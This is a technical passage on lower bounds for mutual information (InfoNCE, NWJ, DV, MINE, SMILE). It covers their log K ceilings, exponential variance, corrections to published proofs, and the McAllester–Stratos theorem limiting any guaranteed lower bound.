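The shortfall is zero only if X and Y are independent. A zero shortfall requires the candidates to have the same distribution whether or not a partner is present, so each single position must also have the same distribution in both cases. A position follows p(x) when there is no partner, but when there is one, it follows p(x|y) with probability 1/K and p(x) otherwise. These distributions are equal only if p(x|y) equals p(x).

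Adding candidates never increases the shortfall. Inserting a fresh independent draw at a random position turns a set of K candidates that includes a partner into a set of K + 1, so by the data-processing inequality the larger set cannot carry more information about y than the smaller one. As K grows, the average ratio r̄ approaches 1 and the shortfall shrinks towards zero.

The weather forecast from the first section has little mutual information with the weather, 0.193 nats. With two candidates, the best InfoNCE value is exactly half of that, because half of the time the positive and the negative are the same weather and choosing between them is a guess.

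Poole and colleagues also derived an upper bound for cases where p(y|x) is known, such as when an encoder adds a known amount of noise. The bound uses ln p(y|x) as the critic and leaves the positive out of the average in the denominator. The lower and upper bounds then enclose the true value without any training. The table gives both for the forecast.

| K | Ceiling, ln K (nats) | Best InfoNCE value (nats) | Upper bound without the positive (nats) |
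|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.096 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.146 | 0.264 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.190 | 0.196 |

At K = 4, the ceiling is seven times the true mutual information, yet the best InfoNCE value is still about a quarter too low. At K = 64, the best value is less than 2% too low.

### Copying one of 1,024 symbols

A second example has much more mutual information. Let X be one of 1,024 equally likely symbols, and let Y be an exact copy of X. The mutual information is then the entropy of X, which is 10 bits.

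The density ratio is 1,024 if a candidate matches y and 0 if it does not. The best classifier therefore rules out every candidate that doesn't match and divides its probability equally among those that do. The positive always matches. A negative matches with probability 1/1,024, in which case nobody could tell it from the positive. If B negatives match, the remaining uncertainty about the position is log₂(1 + B) bits, so

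best value = log₂ K − average of log₂(1 + B)

With 64 candidates, the chance that at least one of the 63 negatives matches the positive is about 6%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.06 bits, so the bound can reach at most 5.94 bits. The classifier picks the right candidate 97% of the time, yet the bound is about four bits below the mutual information of ten bits.

| K | Ceiling (bits) | Best value (bits) | Shortfall (bits) |
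|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 5.94 | 4.06 |
| 256 | 8 | 7.76 | 2.24 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 9.81 | 0.19 |
| 16,384 | 14 | 9.95 | 0.05 |

At K = 1,024, the ceiling equals the true mutual information, but the best value is only 9.17 bits. On average, about one negative matches y, and the resulting ties lower the value by 0.83 bits. Choosing K so that ln K just reaches the expected mutual information therefore still gives an estimate that is too low. In this example, K must be four times as large to bring the error below 0.2 bits.

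Near the ceiling, large differences in mutual information also become small differences in the bound. Suppose Y shows only which of 64 equal groups the symbol belongs to, so the mutual information falls from 10 bits to 6. With 64 candidates, the bound's best value falls only from 5.94 to 5.18 bits. The order is still right, but the 4-bit difference shrinks to about 0.8 bits.

### The approximation in the original derivation

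Van den Oord and colleagues reached the right inequality in 2018, but their derivation does not prove it. They start from the loss of the best critic, which is the average of

ln [ 1 + (1/r₁) Σⱼ rⱼ ]

where r₁ is the density ratio of the positive and the sum runs over the K − 1 negatives. They then make two changes. They replace the sum with K − 1, on the grounds that the ratio of a negative averages 1, and they mark this step as an approximation. This gives ln[1 + (K − 1)/r₁], which they say is at least ln[K/r₁]. The average of ln[K/r₁] is ln K − I(X;Y), the result they want.

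The first change, replacing the sum with its average, can only increase the expression or leave it unchanged, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The derivation therefore shows that the new expression is at least ln K − I(X;Y), but the loss itself could still be smaller than ln K − I(X;Y). In the 1,024-symbol example with K = 1,024, the true loss is 0.83 bits and the approximate expression gives 1.00 bits. Van den Oord and colleagues say that the approximation quickly becomes more accurate as K grows, which is reasonable but does not establish a bound for any particular K.

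The inequality in the second change does not hold for every pair. Subtracting K/r₁ from 1 + (K − 1)/r₁ leaves 1 − 1/r₁, which is negative whenever r₁ is below 1. The inequality therefore holds for a particular pair only if p(x) is at most p(x|c), where c is the conditioning item in van den Oord and colleagues' notation. Many true pairs do not meet this condition. In the weather example, one day in five is a mismatch, with a ratio of 0.4. For K = 2, the left-hand side on such a day is ln 3.5, which is less than the right-hand side, ln 5.

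This step can be repaired because the inequality does hold on average. The average difference between the two sides is the average of ln[(r₁ + K − 1)/K] over true pairs. Averaging over true pairs is the same as averaging over independent pairs weighted by their ratios, so the difference equals the average of r ln[(r + K − 1)/K] over independent pairs. This function of r is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average ratio. The average ratio is 1, where the function is zero, so the average difference is at least zero.

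Poole and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the approximation is unnecessary, but the old derivation is still in use. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (Choi and Kwak, 2026) uses InfoNCE to train a model on combinations such as video and text, and its appendix reproduces both steps. They justify the approximation by saying that the negatives are independent of x, so p(x|z) is approximately p(x) for a negative z. But independence makes the two equal only on average over z. In the 1,024-symbol example, p(x) is 1/1,024, while p(x|z) is 0 for almost every negative and 1 for the rare one that matches. Choi and Kwak's conclusion is still correct, because the later proofs establish it.

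### A Jensen–Shannon divergence with K classes

With two equally likely classes, the best InfoNCE value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class distributions, which is the information a single sample carries about its class. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) applies this to classifiers. The divergence equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the class given the sample, so ln 2 minus a trained classifier's cross-entropy is a lower bound on it. The gap is the average KL divergence of the true class probabilities from the classifier's.

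Ryu and colleagues extend this to InfoNCE by treating the K possible placements of the positive as K classes. They define the K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence as the average KL divergence of each placement's distribution from the equal mixture of all K, and prove that ln K minus the loss never exceeds it. The best critic makes the two equal, so InfoNCE is a tight bound on the K-way divergence but a loose bound on mutual information.

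They conclude that InfoNCE is unsuitable as a direct substitute for mutual information, because it cannot match the true value for any finite K. The exact shortfall confirms that the two differ whenever the variables are dependent. How much this matters depends on the size of the mutual information relative to ln K. With 64 candidates, InfoNCE comes within 2% of the mutual information for the forecast but misses 41% of it for the 1,024 symbols.

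In their October 2025 preprint, Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for the highest value that InfoNCE can reach. If D is the KL divergence in bits between the positive's distribution and the negatives', the formula is

D − log₂ [ (2^D − 1)/K + 1 ]

For D = 2, this gives 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 bits at K = 64, and the paper uses both figures as illustrations. But the formula is wrong, as a smaller version of the copying example shows. Let the positive always be one particular symbol out of four, and let the negatives be uniform over all four, so that D is 2 bits. With K = 4, there are three negatives, and each matches the positive with probability 1/4. The number of matches is 0 or 1 with probability 27/64 each, 2 with probability 9/64 and 3 with probability 1/64. The average remaining uncertainty about which candidate is the positive is 0.68 bits, so the best value is log₂ 4 − 0.68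 = 1.32 bits, which is above the supposed limit of 1.19. At K = 64, the best value is 1.97 bits, also above the stated 1.93.

The error comes from a reversed inequality in the proof. To bound the best value from above, Ryu and colleagues need a lower bound on the shortfall, which is the average of ln r̄. They claim that this average is at least the logarithm of the average of r̄, but it is at most that logarithm. Their result on the K-way divergence does not depend on this step and still holds.

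With the inequality the right way round, the same calculation gives a limit on the shortfall. If R is the average density ratio over true pairs, then the average of r̄ is 1 + (R − 1)/K, and therefore

shortfall ≤ ln [ 1 + (R − 1)/K ]

For the 1,024 symbols, R is 1,024. With K = 16,384 candidates, the inequality limits the shortfall to 0.09 bits, and the actual shortfall is 0.05 bits. R is at least e^I, where I is the mutual information, and a few pairs with very high ratios can make it much larger. In those cases, the inequality guarantees a small shortfall only when K is far above e^I.

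## Lower bounds without the log K ceiling, and their variance

Several other lower bounds on mutual information lack InfoNCE's ln K ceiling and can in principle reach any value. However, each requires the average of an exponential, which is hard to estimate accurately from samples when mutual information is large.

### From Barber–Agakov to NWJ

In 2003, David Barber and Felix Agakov published the bound that the first section gave for a predictive model q(x|y):

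I(X;Y) ≥ average of ln q(x|y) + H(X)

It falls short of the true value by the average KL divergence of p(x|y) from q(x|y), so it is exact when the model is p(x|y). Besides the unknown H(X), it requires a model that assigns proper probabilities to x. Poole and colleagues avoid both requirements by building the model from a critic:

q(x|y) = p(x) · exp f(x,y) / Z(y)

Z(y) is the average of exp f(x,y) over x drawn from p(x), and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of ln p(x) is −H(X), which cancels the entropy in the bound and leaves

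I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over true pairs − average of ln Z(y)

The first average is easy to estimate. The second requires a separate partition function for every y, each inside a logarithm.

The next two bounds simplify the second term. The Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound subtracts ln Z instead, where Z is the average of exp f over all independent pairs. This is still a lower bound because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) subtracts Z/e, which is never less than ln Z. With g = exp(f − 1), the NWJ bound becomes 1 + average of ln g − average of g, the older bound from which Poole and colleagues derived InfoNCE.

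| Bound | Formula | Optimal model or critic |
|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | average of ln q(x\|y) + H(X) | q(x\|y) = p(x\|y) |
| Unnormalised Barber–Agakov | average of f − average of ln Z(y) | ln r(x,y) + any function of y |
| Donsker–Varadhan | average of f − ln Z | ln r(x,y) + any constant |
| NWJ | average of f − Z/e | ln r(x,y) + 1 |

Each simplification makes the bound less tolerant of errors in the critic. For any given critic, the NWJ bound is never above the DV bound. If the critic is ln r + 3, for example, DV is still exact, but NWJ is e² − 3 ≈ 4.4 nats too low. If the critic is instead ln r + 1 for half of all items y and ln r − 1 for the rest, the unnormalised bound is still exact, but DV is 0.43 nats too low.

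### MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) proposed MINE in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. MINE trains a neural network critic to maximise the DV bound, using both true pairs and independent pairs in each batch. On 20-dimensional Gaussian data, it was clearly more accurate than a standard estimator based on distances between neighbouring points.

The logarithm causes a problem in training. The gradient of ln Z is one average divided by another, and replacing both with batch averages gives a biased gradient. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by using a moving average over many batches in the denominator. Poole and colleagues later showed that this corrected gradient is an exact, unbiased gradient of a different lower bound. They start from the inequality

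ln Z(y) ≤ Z(y)/a(y) + ln a(y) − 1

which holds for any positive a(y). Setting a(y) to e gives NWJ, and setting it to the moving average gives MINE's corrected gradient. They recommend reporting the value of this bound instead of the DV value.

### Why a sampled DV value is not a bound

The DV inequality holds for exact averages, but a sample can give a very different value. In the previous section's example of copying one of 1,024 symbols, the mutual information is 6.93 nats. Suppose the critic scores 100 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Every true pair matches, as does an average of one in 1,024 independent pairs. The exact DV value is therefore 100 − ln(e¹⁰⁰/1,024), or 6.93 nats, which matches the mutual information.

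When it is estimated from 64 true pairs and 64 independent pairs, the probability that none of the independent pairs match is 94%. The sampled Z is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate is 100 nats. If exactly one independent pair matches, the estimate is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. With a score of 1,000 for a match, the usual estimate would be 1,000 nats. The critic is fixed in advance, so memorisation does not contribute to this error.

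A sampled ln Z is too low on average, so the sampled DV value is on average higher than the exact bound. The exact bound is itself at or below the mutual information, and either error can be larger, so the sampled DV value is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The sampled NWJ value is a valid lower bound on average if the critic does not depend on the sample, but a single sample can still give a value above the mutual information.

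McAllester and Stratos use the same effect to argue that a guaranteed DV estimate cannot be large. Suppose the scores range from 0 to F. The highest estimate is F, when all true pairs score F and all independent pairs score 0. But N draws miss an event with probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time, so even if every sampled independent pair scores 0, one independent pair in N could still score F. Z would then be at least e^F/N. An estimate that allows for this must subtract F − ln N, which leaves at most ln N. They keep the argument informal because their general theorem, the subject of the next section, covers every estimator with such a guarantee.

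### The error in MINE's sample-size theorem

This argument conflicts with a theorem of Belghazi and colleagues. They assume that the critic's scores lie between −M and M and change smoothly with the network's bounded parameters. They claim that the number of samples needed to estimate the network's best exact DV value to within ε is proportional to 1/ε² and, apart from logarithms, grows no faster than M³.

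The proof has to control the sample averages of f and exp f. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded variable is likely to be from its expected value. The number of samples it requires grows with the square of the variable's range, which is 2M for f and almost e^M for exp f, but the proof uses M² for both. McAllester and Stratos found this mistake and concluded that the required number of samples is exponential in M.

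An exponential dependence on M is also an exponential dependence on mutual information, because M must be at least half of the mutual information being measured. If all scores lie between −M and M, the DV value cannot exceed 2M. Measuring 10 nats therefore requires M to be at least 5, and at M = 5, M² is 25 while e^(2M) is about 22,000.

The last step of the proof has a second gap. An earlier line correctly states that taking the logarithm can magnify an error in the average of exp f by up to e^M, but the last step omits this factor. Including it raises the number of samples this method of proof requires to about e^(4M).

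The mistake concerns how quickly MINE converges. The separate theorem that MINE converges, given a suitable network and enough data, does not use the faulty step. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds for neural DV estimators, including MINE, under its own conditions. Unlike Belghazi and colleagues' theorem, these bounds also account for the limited size of the network.

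### The variance is exponential even with a perfect critic

Song and Ermon proved that better training cannot solve the problem. Suppose we already have the optimal NWJ critic, 1 + ln r. The estimate from N true pairs and N separately drawn independent pairs is then

1 + average of ln r over the true pairs − average of r over the independent pairs

The proof finds the variance of the last average:

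1. Over independent pairs, r averages exactly 1, so its variance is the average of r² minus 1.
2. The density ratio converts averages over independent pairs into averages over true pairs, so the average of r² over independent pairs equals the average of r over true pairs.
3. The average of r over true pairs is at least e raised to the average of ln r, which is e^I. The variance of r is therefore at least e^I − 1.
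4. Averaging over N independent pairs divides the variance by N. The true pairs are a separate sample, so they can only add to the variance of the estimate.

Hence

variance of the NWJ estimate ≥ (e^I − 1)/N

With a mutual information of 10 nats and N = 1,024, the standard deviation of the NWJ estimate is at least 4.6 nats. Reducing it to 1 nat takes at least 22,025 independent pairs, almost exactly the number of candidates that InfoNCE needs before its ceiling reaches 10 nats. With too few samples, InfoNCE underestimates the mutual information, while the NWJ estimate has high variance.

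In the copying example, the variance of the last average is exactly (e^I − 1)/N, because every true pair has the same ratio, 1,024. With 64 independent pairs, the estimate is 7.93 nats 94% of the time, when no independent pair matches. Otherwise, it is usually −8.07 nats, because a single match lowers it by 16. The estimates average to the correct 6.93 nats, but each one is off by at least 1 nat.

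For other distributions, the variance can be far above the minimum. In the correlated-Gaussian problem, the average ratio over true pairs is e^(2I), so the variance is about e^(2I)/N. At 10 nats and N = 1,024, the standard deviation is about 690 nats. Almost all of the variance comes from pairs so rare that an experiment with a feasible number of runs would never include them, so the measured variance can be much smaller than the true variance.

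Song and Ermon also proved a version for the DV bound, in which N times the variance approaches a limit of at least e^I − 1 as N grows. This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a minimum variance for any particular N. An imperfect critic can have a lower variance, but its bound is then looser. Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder (2020), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding*, extended the analysis to such critics and found that the variance grows exponentially with the amount of information the critic implies, whether or not that amount is correct.

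### Gaussian tests and the interpolated bound

In 2019, Poole and colleagues compared these bounds on the 20-dimensional Gaussian problem and on its cubic version from the first section. They also tried training the critic to classify each pair as true or independent and then inserting it into the NWJ formula, because training on NWJ directly can be unstable.

Their main proposal was a bound that lies between NWJ and InfoNCE. It has the form 1 + average of ln g − average of g, with

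g = exp f(x₁,y) / [ α·m + (1 − α)·q(y) ]

Here m is the average of exp f over the K candidates, including the positive x₁, and q(y) is a learned positive function. The second average uses items y that are unrelated to the candidates. Setting α to 1 gives InfoNCE, and 0 gives a bound of the NWJ type. The ratio g cannot exceed K/α, so a smaller α allows the bound to reach higher values. With 64 candidates and α = 0.01, ln(K/α) is 8.76 nats, compared with 4.16 for InfoNCE. Poole and colleagues give ln(K/α) as the ceiling, but the bound can exceed it by up to 1 nat when α is below 1, because the average of g over unrelated items can then be close to zero.

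The table shows their estimates after they had tuned the learning rate, network and batch size (up to 512) for each method.

| Method | Gaussian, true value 2 | Gaussian, 6 | Gaussian, 10 | Cubic, 2 | Cubic, 6 | Cubic, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 1.9 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| InfoNCE | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| NWJ | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| NWJ with a classifier as critic | 1.2 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 7.6 |

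The interpolated bound was the best or tied for best throughout. These results are favourable to every method, because with real data the true value is unknown and cannot be used for tuning.

Poole and colleagues also measured how accurately each bound gives the gradient direction for training an encoder. InfoNCE-like settings were best when batch size and mutual information were both small, and NWJ-like settings were best when both were large.

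### SMILE

Song and Ermon tried to reduce the variance directly by limiting how much any one pair can contribute to the partition function. Their estimator, SMILE, is

average of f over true pairs − ln [ average of clip(exp f) over independent pairs ]

where the clip function raises values below e^(−τ) to e^(−τ) and lowers values above e^τ to e^τ. They train the critic as a yes-or-no classifier. A smaller τ reduces the variance but can add bias, and an infinite τ gives the DV formula. They state that the variance of the clipped average is at most (e^τ − e^(−τ))/(4N). The difference in this formula should be squared, because the variance of a bounded variable can be as large as a quarter of its squared range.

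They tested the estimators on the same two problems, with batches of 64. The table gives the results for a true mutual information of 10 nats. "Generative" stands for three models, of p(x,y), p(x) and p(y), whose log probabilities give an estimate of mutual information without a critic.

| Method | Gaussian: bias | Gaussian: variance | Cubic: bias | Cubic: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.89 | 0.00 | 5.99 | 0.01 |
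| NWJ | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 | 3.23 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Generative | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.55 | 1.02 |

On the Gaussian problem, SMILE had a much lower variance than NWJ, mostly because it trains the critic as a classifier and uses the DV formula. These two changes reduced the variance from 99 to 1.54, and clipping reduced it further to 0.34.

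SMILE is also no longer a lower bound, even with exact averages. In the copying example with the perfect critic and τ = 5, clipping reduces each match's contribution to the partition function from 1,024 to 148. The partition function therefore falls from 1 to 0.15, and SMILE gives 8.82 nats when the true value is 6.93. Fritschek and colleagues note that SMILE can be too high or too low and that choosing τ is an open problem. Ryu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that McAllester and Stratos's limit still applies to MINE and SMILE. The limit rules out a large guaranteed lower bound from either, but their values can still be large because neither has a guarantee.

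*A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) replaces the logarithm of the average with an average of logarithms, which rare pairs affect much less. The result is still a lower bound only if one of its parameters is large enough for the spread of the exponentiated scores, and that spread has to be estimated or assumed.

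### Three self-consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information between real images, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates obey rules that mutual information itself obeys. An estimator that is wrong by a constant factor would pass, and they argue that it could still be useful for training. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs):

1. **Independence.** X is an image and Y is its top t rows. The estimate should be zero when no rows are visible and should not fall as t increases.
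2. **Data processing.** X is two copies of an image, and Y is the top t rows of one copy and the top t − 3 rows of the other. The shorter strip adds nothing, so the estimate should equal the one for a single image and its top t rows, a ratio of 1.
3. **Additivity.** This is the previous section's test with two independent images, which should give twice the estimate for one, a ratio of 2.

InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE used the same convolutional network. The generative method used variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and reconstruct it.

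| Method | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed unless t was very small |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed unless t was very small |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed unless t was very small |
| Generative | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Nearly perfect |

Song and Ermon suggest that numerical instability may explain MINE's failure on MNIST, and that limited model capacity may explain the generative method's failure on CIFAR-10. Foresti and colleagues note that separately trained models of p(x,y), p(x) and p(y) are usually inconsistent with one another, which adds bias. This plausibly explains the generative method's errors at low mutual information.

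Passing the data-processing test is weak evidence by itself. An estimator that always returns the same positive number has a ratio of exactly 1, so it passes this test but fails additivity, which requires a ratio of 2. When Song and Ermon replaced the missing rows with random scaling, rotation or shifting of MNIST images, InfoNCE's ratio was 1.00 in all three data-processing tests and all three additivity tests, as expected of an estimator at its ceiling. The generative method's additivity ratios fell to 1.89, 1.58 and 1.28. MINE's additivity ratio for rotation was close to 2, at 2.09, but its data-processing ratio for rotation was 1.30, when it should have been at most 1.

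Later work has repeated the tests with newer estimators. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) compared methods including InfoNCE and SMILE, and found that most gave zero for independent MNIST data. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) tested InfoNCE, SMILE and a family of newer critic-based estimators on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. Almost all passed the first two tests, but none passed additivity. *MMG* (2025), an estimator that uses diffusion models (generative models that learn to remove noise from data), passed all three on MNIST.

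An estimator can pass these tests and still be inaccurate, as Song and Ermon pointed out. For example, *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that its estimator, which transforms the data to look Gaussian, may favour data for which this is easy. The independence test cannot reveal this bias, and the data-processing test can reveal it only in theory.

Tests where the true value is known have not identified a single best method either. In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared three classes of estimator on synthetic data and real images: lower bounds (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE), nearest-neighbour estimators and diffusion-based estimators. Each class was consistently the best in some settings. Foresti and colleagues list the number of samples required, which grows exponentially with mutual information, among the fundamental barriers to estimating it.

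## The theorem that limits every guaranteed lower bound

InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K, and the NWJ and DV estimates need a number of samples that grows exponentially with mutual information. Each of these results concerns one formula, but McAllester and Stratos showed that no formula can avoid such limits if its value must be a guaranteed lower bound for every distribution.

### The statement and what it implies for real sample sizes

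Let B be any rule that turns N independent pairs into a number. It may train a network, search over millions of critics or use unlimited computing time. Suppose that for every distribution of X and Y,

B ≤ I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99

Then for every distribution, and any N of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96

The rule must give a valid lower bound on every distribution, including contrived ones that nobody expects to encounter, and this requirement limits how large a bound it can give on ordinary ones too.

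The conclusion has to allow exceptions because the condition lets the rule be wrong on 1% of samples. A rule that ignored the data, returning 0 in 99% of cases and infinity in the rest, would meet the condition, and no theorem could cap its largest value. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) describes this trivial rule for a related problem.

The table gives the limit for several sample sizes, next to the largest value InfoNCE could return if all N pairs formed a single batch.

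| Pairs N | InfoNCE ceiling, ln N (nats) | Limit, 2 ln N + 5 (nats) | Limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| 68,348 | 11.1 | 27.3 | 39.3 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 32.6 | 47.1 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| 10¹⁷ | 39.1 | 83.3 | 120.2 |

McAllester and Stratos used 68,348 training pairs of related news articles and estimated the mutual information at about 120 bits, but their estimator has no guarantee. No guaranteed lower bound could reliably have exceeded 39 bits with that many pairs. A guaranteed bound of 120 bits would need about 10¹⁷ pairs, because ten times as much data raises the limit by only 6.6 bits (4.6 nats).

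### The proof for KL divergence

McAllester and Stratos first prove a limit for KL divergence, of which mutual information is a special case. The rule knows one distribution, p, exactly and sees N samples from another, q. It returns a number that, for every p and q, is at most KL(p‖q) with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that for N of at least 2, this number is then at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the divergence is. The proof builds a decoy that resembles q but has a small divergence:

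1. Let q̃ be a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise.
2. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p. The log ratio ln(p/q̃) is therefore never above ln N, and neither is its average, KL(p‖q̃).
3. The guarantee covers q̃ as well, so the rule exceeds ln N on at most a fraction δ of samples from q̃.
4. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, a sample of size N from q̃ contains no draw from p. Such a sample is exactly like one from q.
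5. If the rule exceeded ln N on more than 4δ of the samples from q, it would therefore exceed ln N on more than δ of the samples from q̃, which step 3 forbids.

For mutual information, p is the joint distribution and q is the product of its marginals. McAllester and Stratos apply the result to someone who knows the joint distribution but can only sample from the marginals, a setting they call "arguably awkward". This application has a gap because the decoy q̃, a mixture of independent and true pairs, is not a product of marginals, so a rule meant only for mutual information need not give a valid bound for it. Someone who knows the joint distribution could in principle compute the marginals and the exact mutual information without any samples. The KL theorem does cover methods that guarantee a lower bound on the divergence between any two distributions, as a certified DV bound would.

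### The proof for entropy

The main theorem instead limits guaranteed lower bounds on entropy. This is enough because mutual information between discrete variables never exceeds the entropy H(X), so any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy.

The entropy theorem covers rules that see only the repetition counts of a sample: how many symbols occurred once, how many twice, and so on. If such a rule is valid with probability 1 − δ for every distribution, then for N of at least 50 and any k of at least 2, its value is at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. The decoy this time is a distribution with few symbols:

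1. Sort the symbols from most to least probable, and leave the first kN² as they are.
2. Take all the probability that remains, the tail, and spread it evenly over the next kN² symbols. The new distribution has at most 2kN² symbols, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). (If the original has no more symbols than that, its own entropy is already below the limit.)
3. No tail symbol has a probability above 1/(kN²), before or after the change. Before it, the symbols are in descending order, so the one in position i cannot have a probability above 1/i.
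4. A sample of N draws contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair lands on the same tail symbol with probability at most 1/(kN²). The chance that any tail symbol repeats is therefore below 1/(2k).
5. If no tail symbol repeats, each tail draw adds one to the number of symbols that occurred once, whichever symbol it was. The counts give no sign of the change.

Step 4 is the birthday paradox calculation, which shows that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Here the "year" has at least kN² days and the group has N people, so a shared birthday is unlikely.

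The main theorem follows from setting δ = 0.01 and, for example, k = 34. The probability of an exception is then below 0.04, and ln(2k) is about 4.22, which is less than 5.

One line of the published proof is slightly wrong to treat the repetition counts as having exactly the same distribution in both cases, given that no tail symbol repeats. Excluding samples with repeats changes the expected number of tail draws by slightly different amounts in the two cases. The result still holds if the two samples are drawn together, with the same common symbols and with tail draws in the same places. The counts then differ only if a tail symbol repeats in either sample, which has probability below 1/k.

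McAllester and Stratos also explain intuitively why large entropies are hard to certify. A lower bound on the entropy of news articles, for example, would prove that no model, however intelligent, could predict them better than the bound allows. Unsurprisingly, a modest sample cannot prove this.

### From repetition counts to any function of the sample

The main theorem covers any function of the sample, but the entropy theorem covers only functions of the repetition counts. McAllester and Stratos connect the two by remarking that the counts contain everything relevant to estimating entropy. This is reasonable for a rule that treats symbols as meaningless labels, but the decoy may not work against a rule that also uses which symbols it received. The proof moves the tail onto a particular list of symbols, so a rule with that list built in could return a large value whenever a draw fell outside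 the list, and step 5 would not apply.

This gap can be closed by taking the decoy's symbols at random from the true distribution, so that no rule can know them in advance. The argument is also shorter and works directly with pairs:

1. Draw M = kN² pairs from the true distribution and write them in a list. The decoy distribution picks an entry from this list, each with probability 1/M.
2. The position in the list determines the pair, and there are only M positions. The mutual information under the decoy is therefore at most ln M, which is 2 ln N + ln k.
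3. The guarantee covers the decoy, whichever list came up. The rule exceeds ln M on at most a fraction δ of samples from it.
4. Draw N entries from a fresh random list. If they all come from different positions, they are simply N independent draws from the true distribution. The chance that some position repeats is at most N(N − 1)/(2M), which is below 1/(2k).
5. On samples from the true distribution, the rule therefore exceeds ln M with probability less than δ + 1/(2k).

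With δ = 0.01 and k = 17, any guaranteed lower bound is at most 2 ln N + 2.84 with probability at least 0.96. This limit is slightly stronger than the published one and holds for any N. For a million pairs, the limit is 30.5 nats. A million pairs are too few to show whether more than 17 trillion different pairs exist, and 17 trillion equally likely pairs have a mutual information of at most 30.5 nats.

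The argument extends to rules whose guarantee covers only continuous variables with a density. We replace each listed pair with a tiny cloud, spreading x and y independently around their listed values. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information is still at most ln M. If the clouds are small enough, a sample from them is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the true density.

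Statisticians use this device for other impossibility results. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it the sample-resample construction and prove the bound in step 4 as a general lemma. Müller and colleagues use it to study whether data can show that every model in a class is imperfect. If the class is flexible enough to fit far more than N² data points exactly, no rule that is valid for every distribution can reach that conclusion much more often than the trivial rule does. They trace such results to Bahadur and Savage, who proved in 1956 that one cannot draw valid conclusions about a mean without assuming something about the distribution.

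### How close a guaranteed bound can come

The factor of 2 in 2 ln N cannot be removed by a tighter proof, because repeated values in a sample carry information about entropy. The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws coincide, and minus its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which never exceeds H(X). *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) analyses the natural estimate of the collision probability, which is the number of coincidences in a sample divided by the number of pairs of draws.

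If the collision probability is 60/N² or more, N draws contain a repeat with probability above 0.99. A rule that returns 2 ln N − 4.1 when all N draws differ, and 0 otherwise, is therefore a valid lower bound on entropy. If a million draws all differ, the bound is 23.5 nats.

The same idea works for mutual information when Y is an exact copy of X. Suppose the rule returns 2 ln N − 5.1 if x equals y in every pair and no symbol repeats, and 0 otherwise. For N of at least 2,000, this is a valid 99% lower bound for every distribution. Except in very unlikely samples, the rule returns the larger value only if true pairs almost always match and independent pairs match with probability at most about 150/N². The information that "match or no match" carries about whether a pair is true or independent is then at least about ln(N²/150), or 2 ln N − 5, and by the data-processing inequality the mutual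 information is at least as large.

When y is a copy of x and x has very high entropy, this rule certifies 22.5 nats from a million pairs, while InfoNCE could reach only 13.8 with all million in one batch. The square arises because N true pairs can supply N(N − 1) mismatched ones. In the KL theorem, the rule has only N draws from q, so the limit is ln N. But the matching rule succeeds because the relation between x and y is so simple. For most data, nobody knows a test that almost every true pair passes and almost every independent pair fails.

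Guaranteed bounds also exist without assuming a particular form of relation between the variables. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that both variables have known, finite sets of values. It bounds how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities, then how much mutual information could change over that distance. In one example, Y copies a fair binary X with a 10% error rate, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 pairs, the basic method gives a 95% lower limit of 0.382 bits, and a refined one gives 0.516. Variables with infinitely many possible values can be sorted into fixed bins first, and the lower limit remains valid because binning cannot add information.

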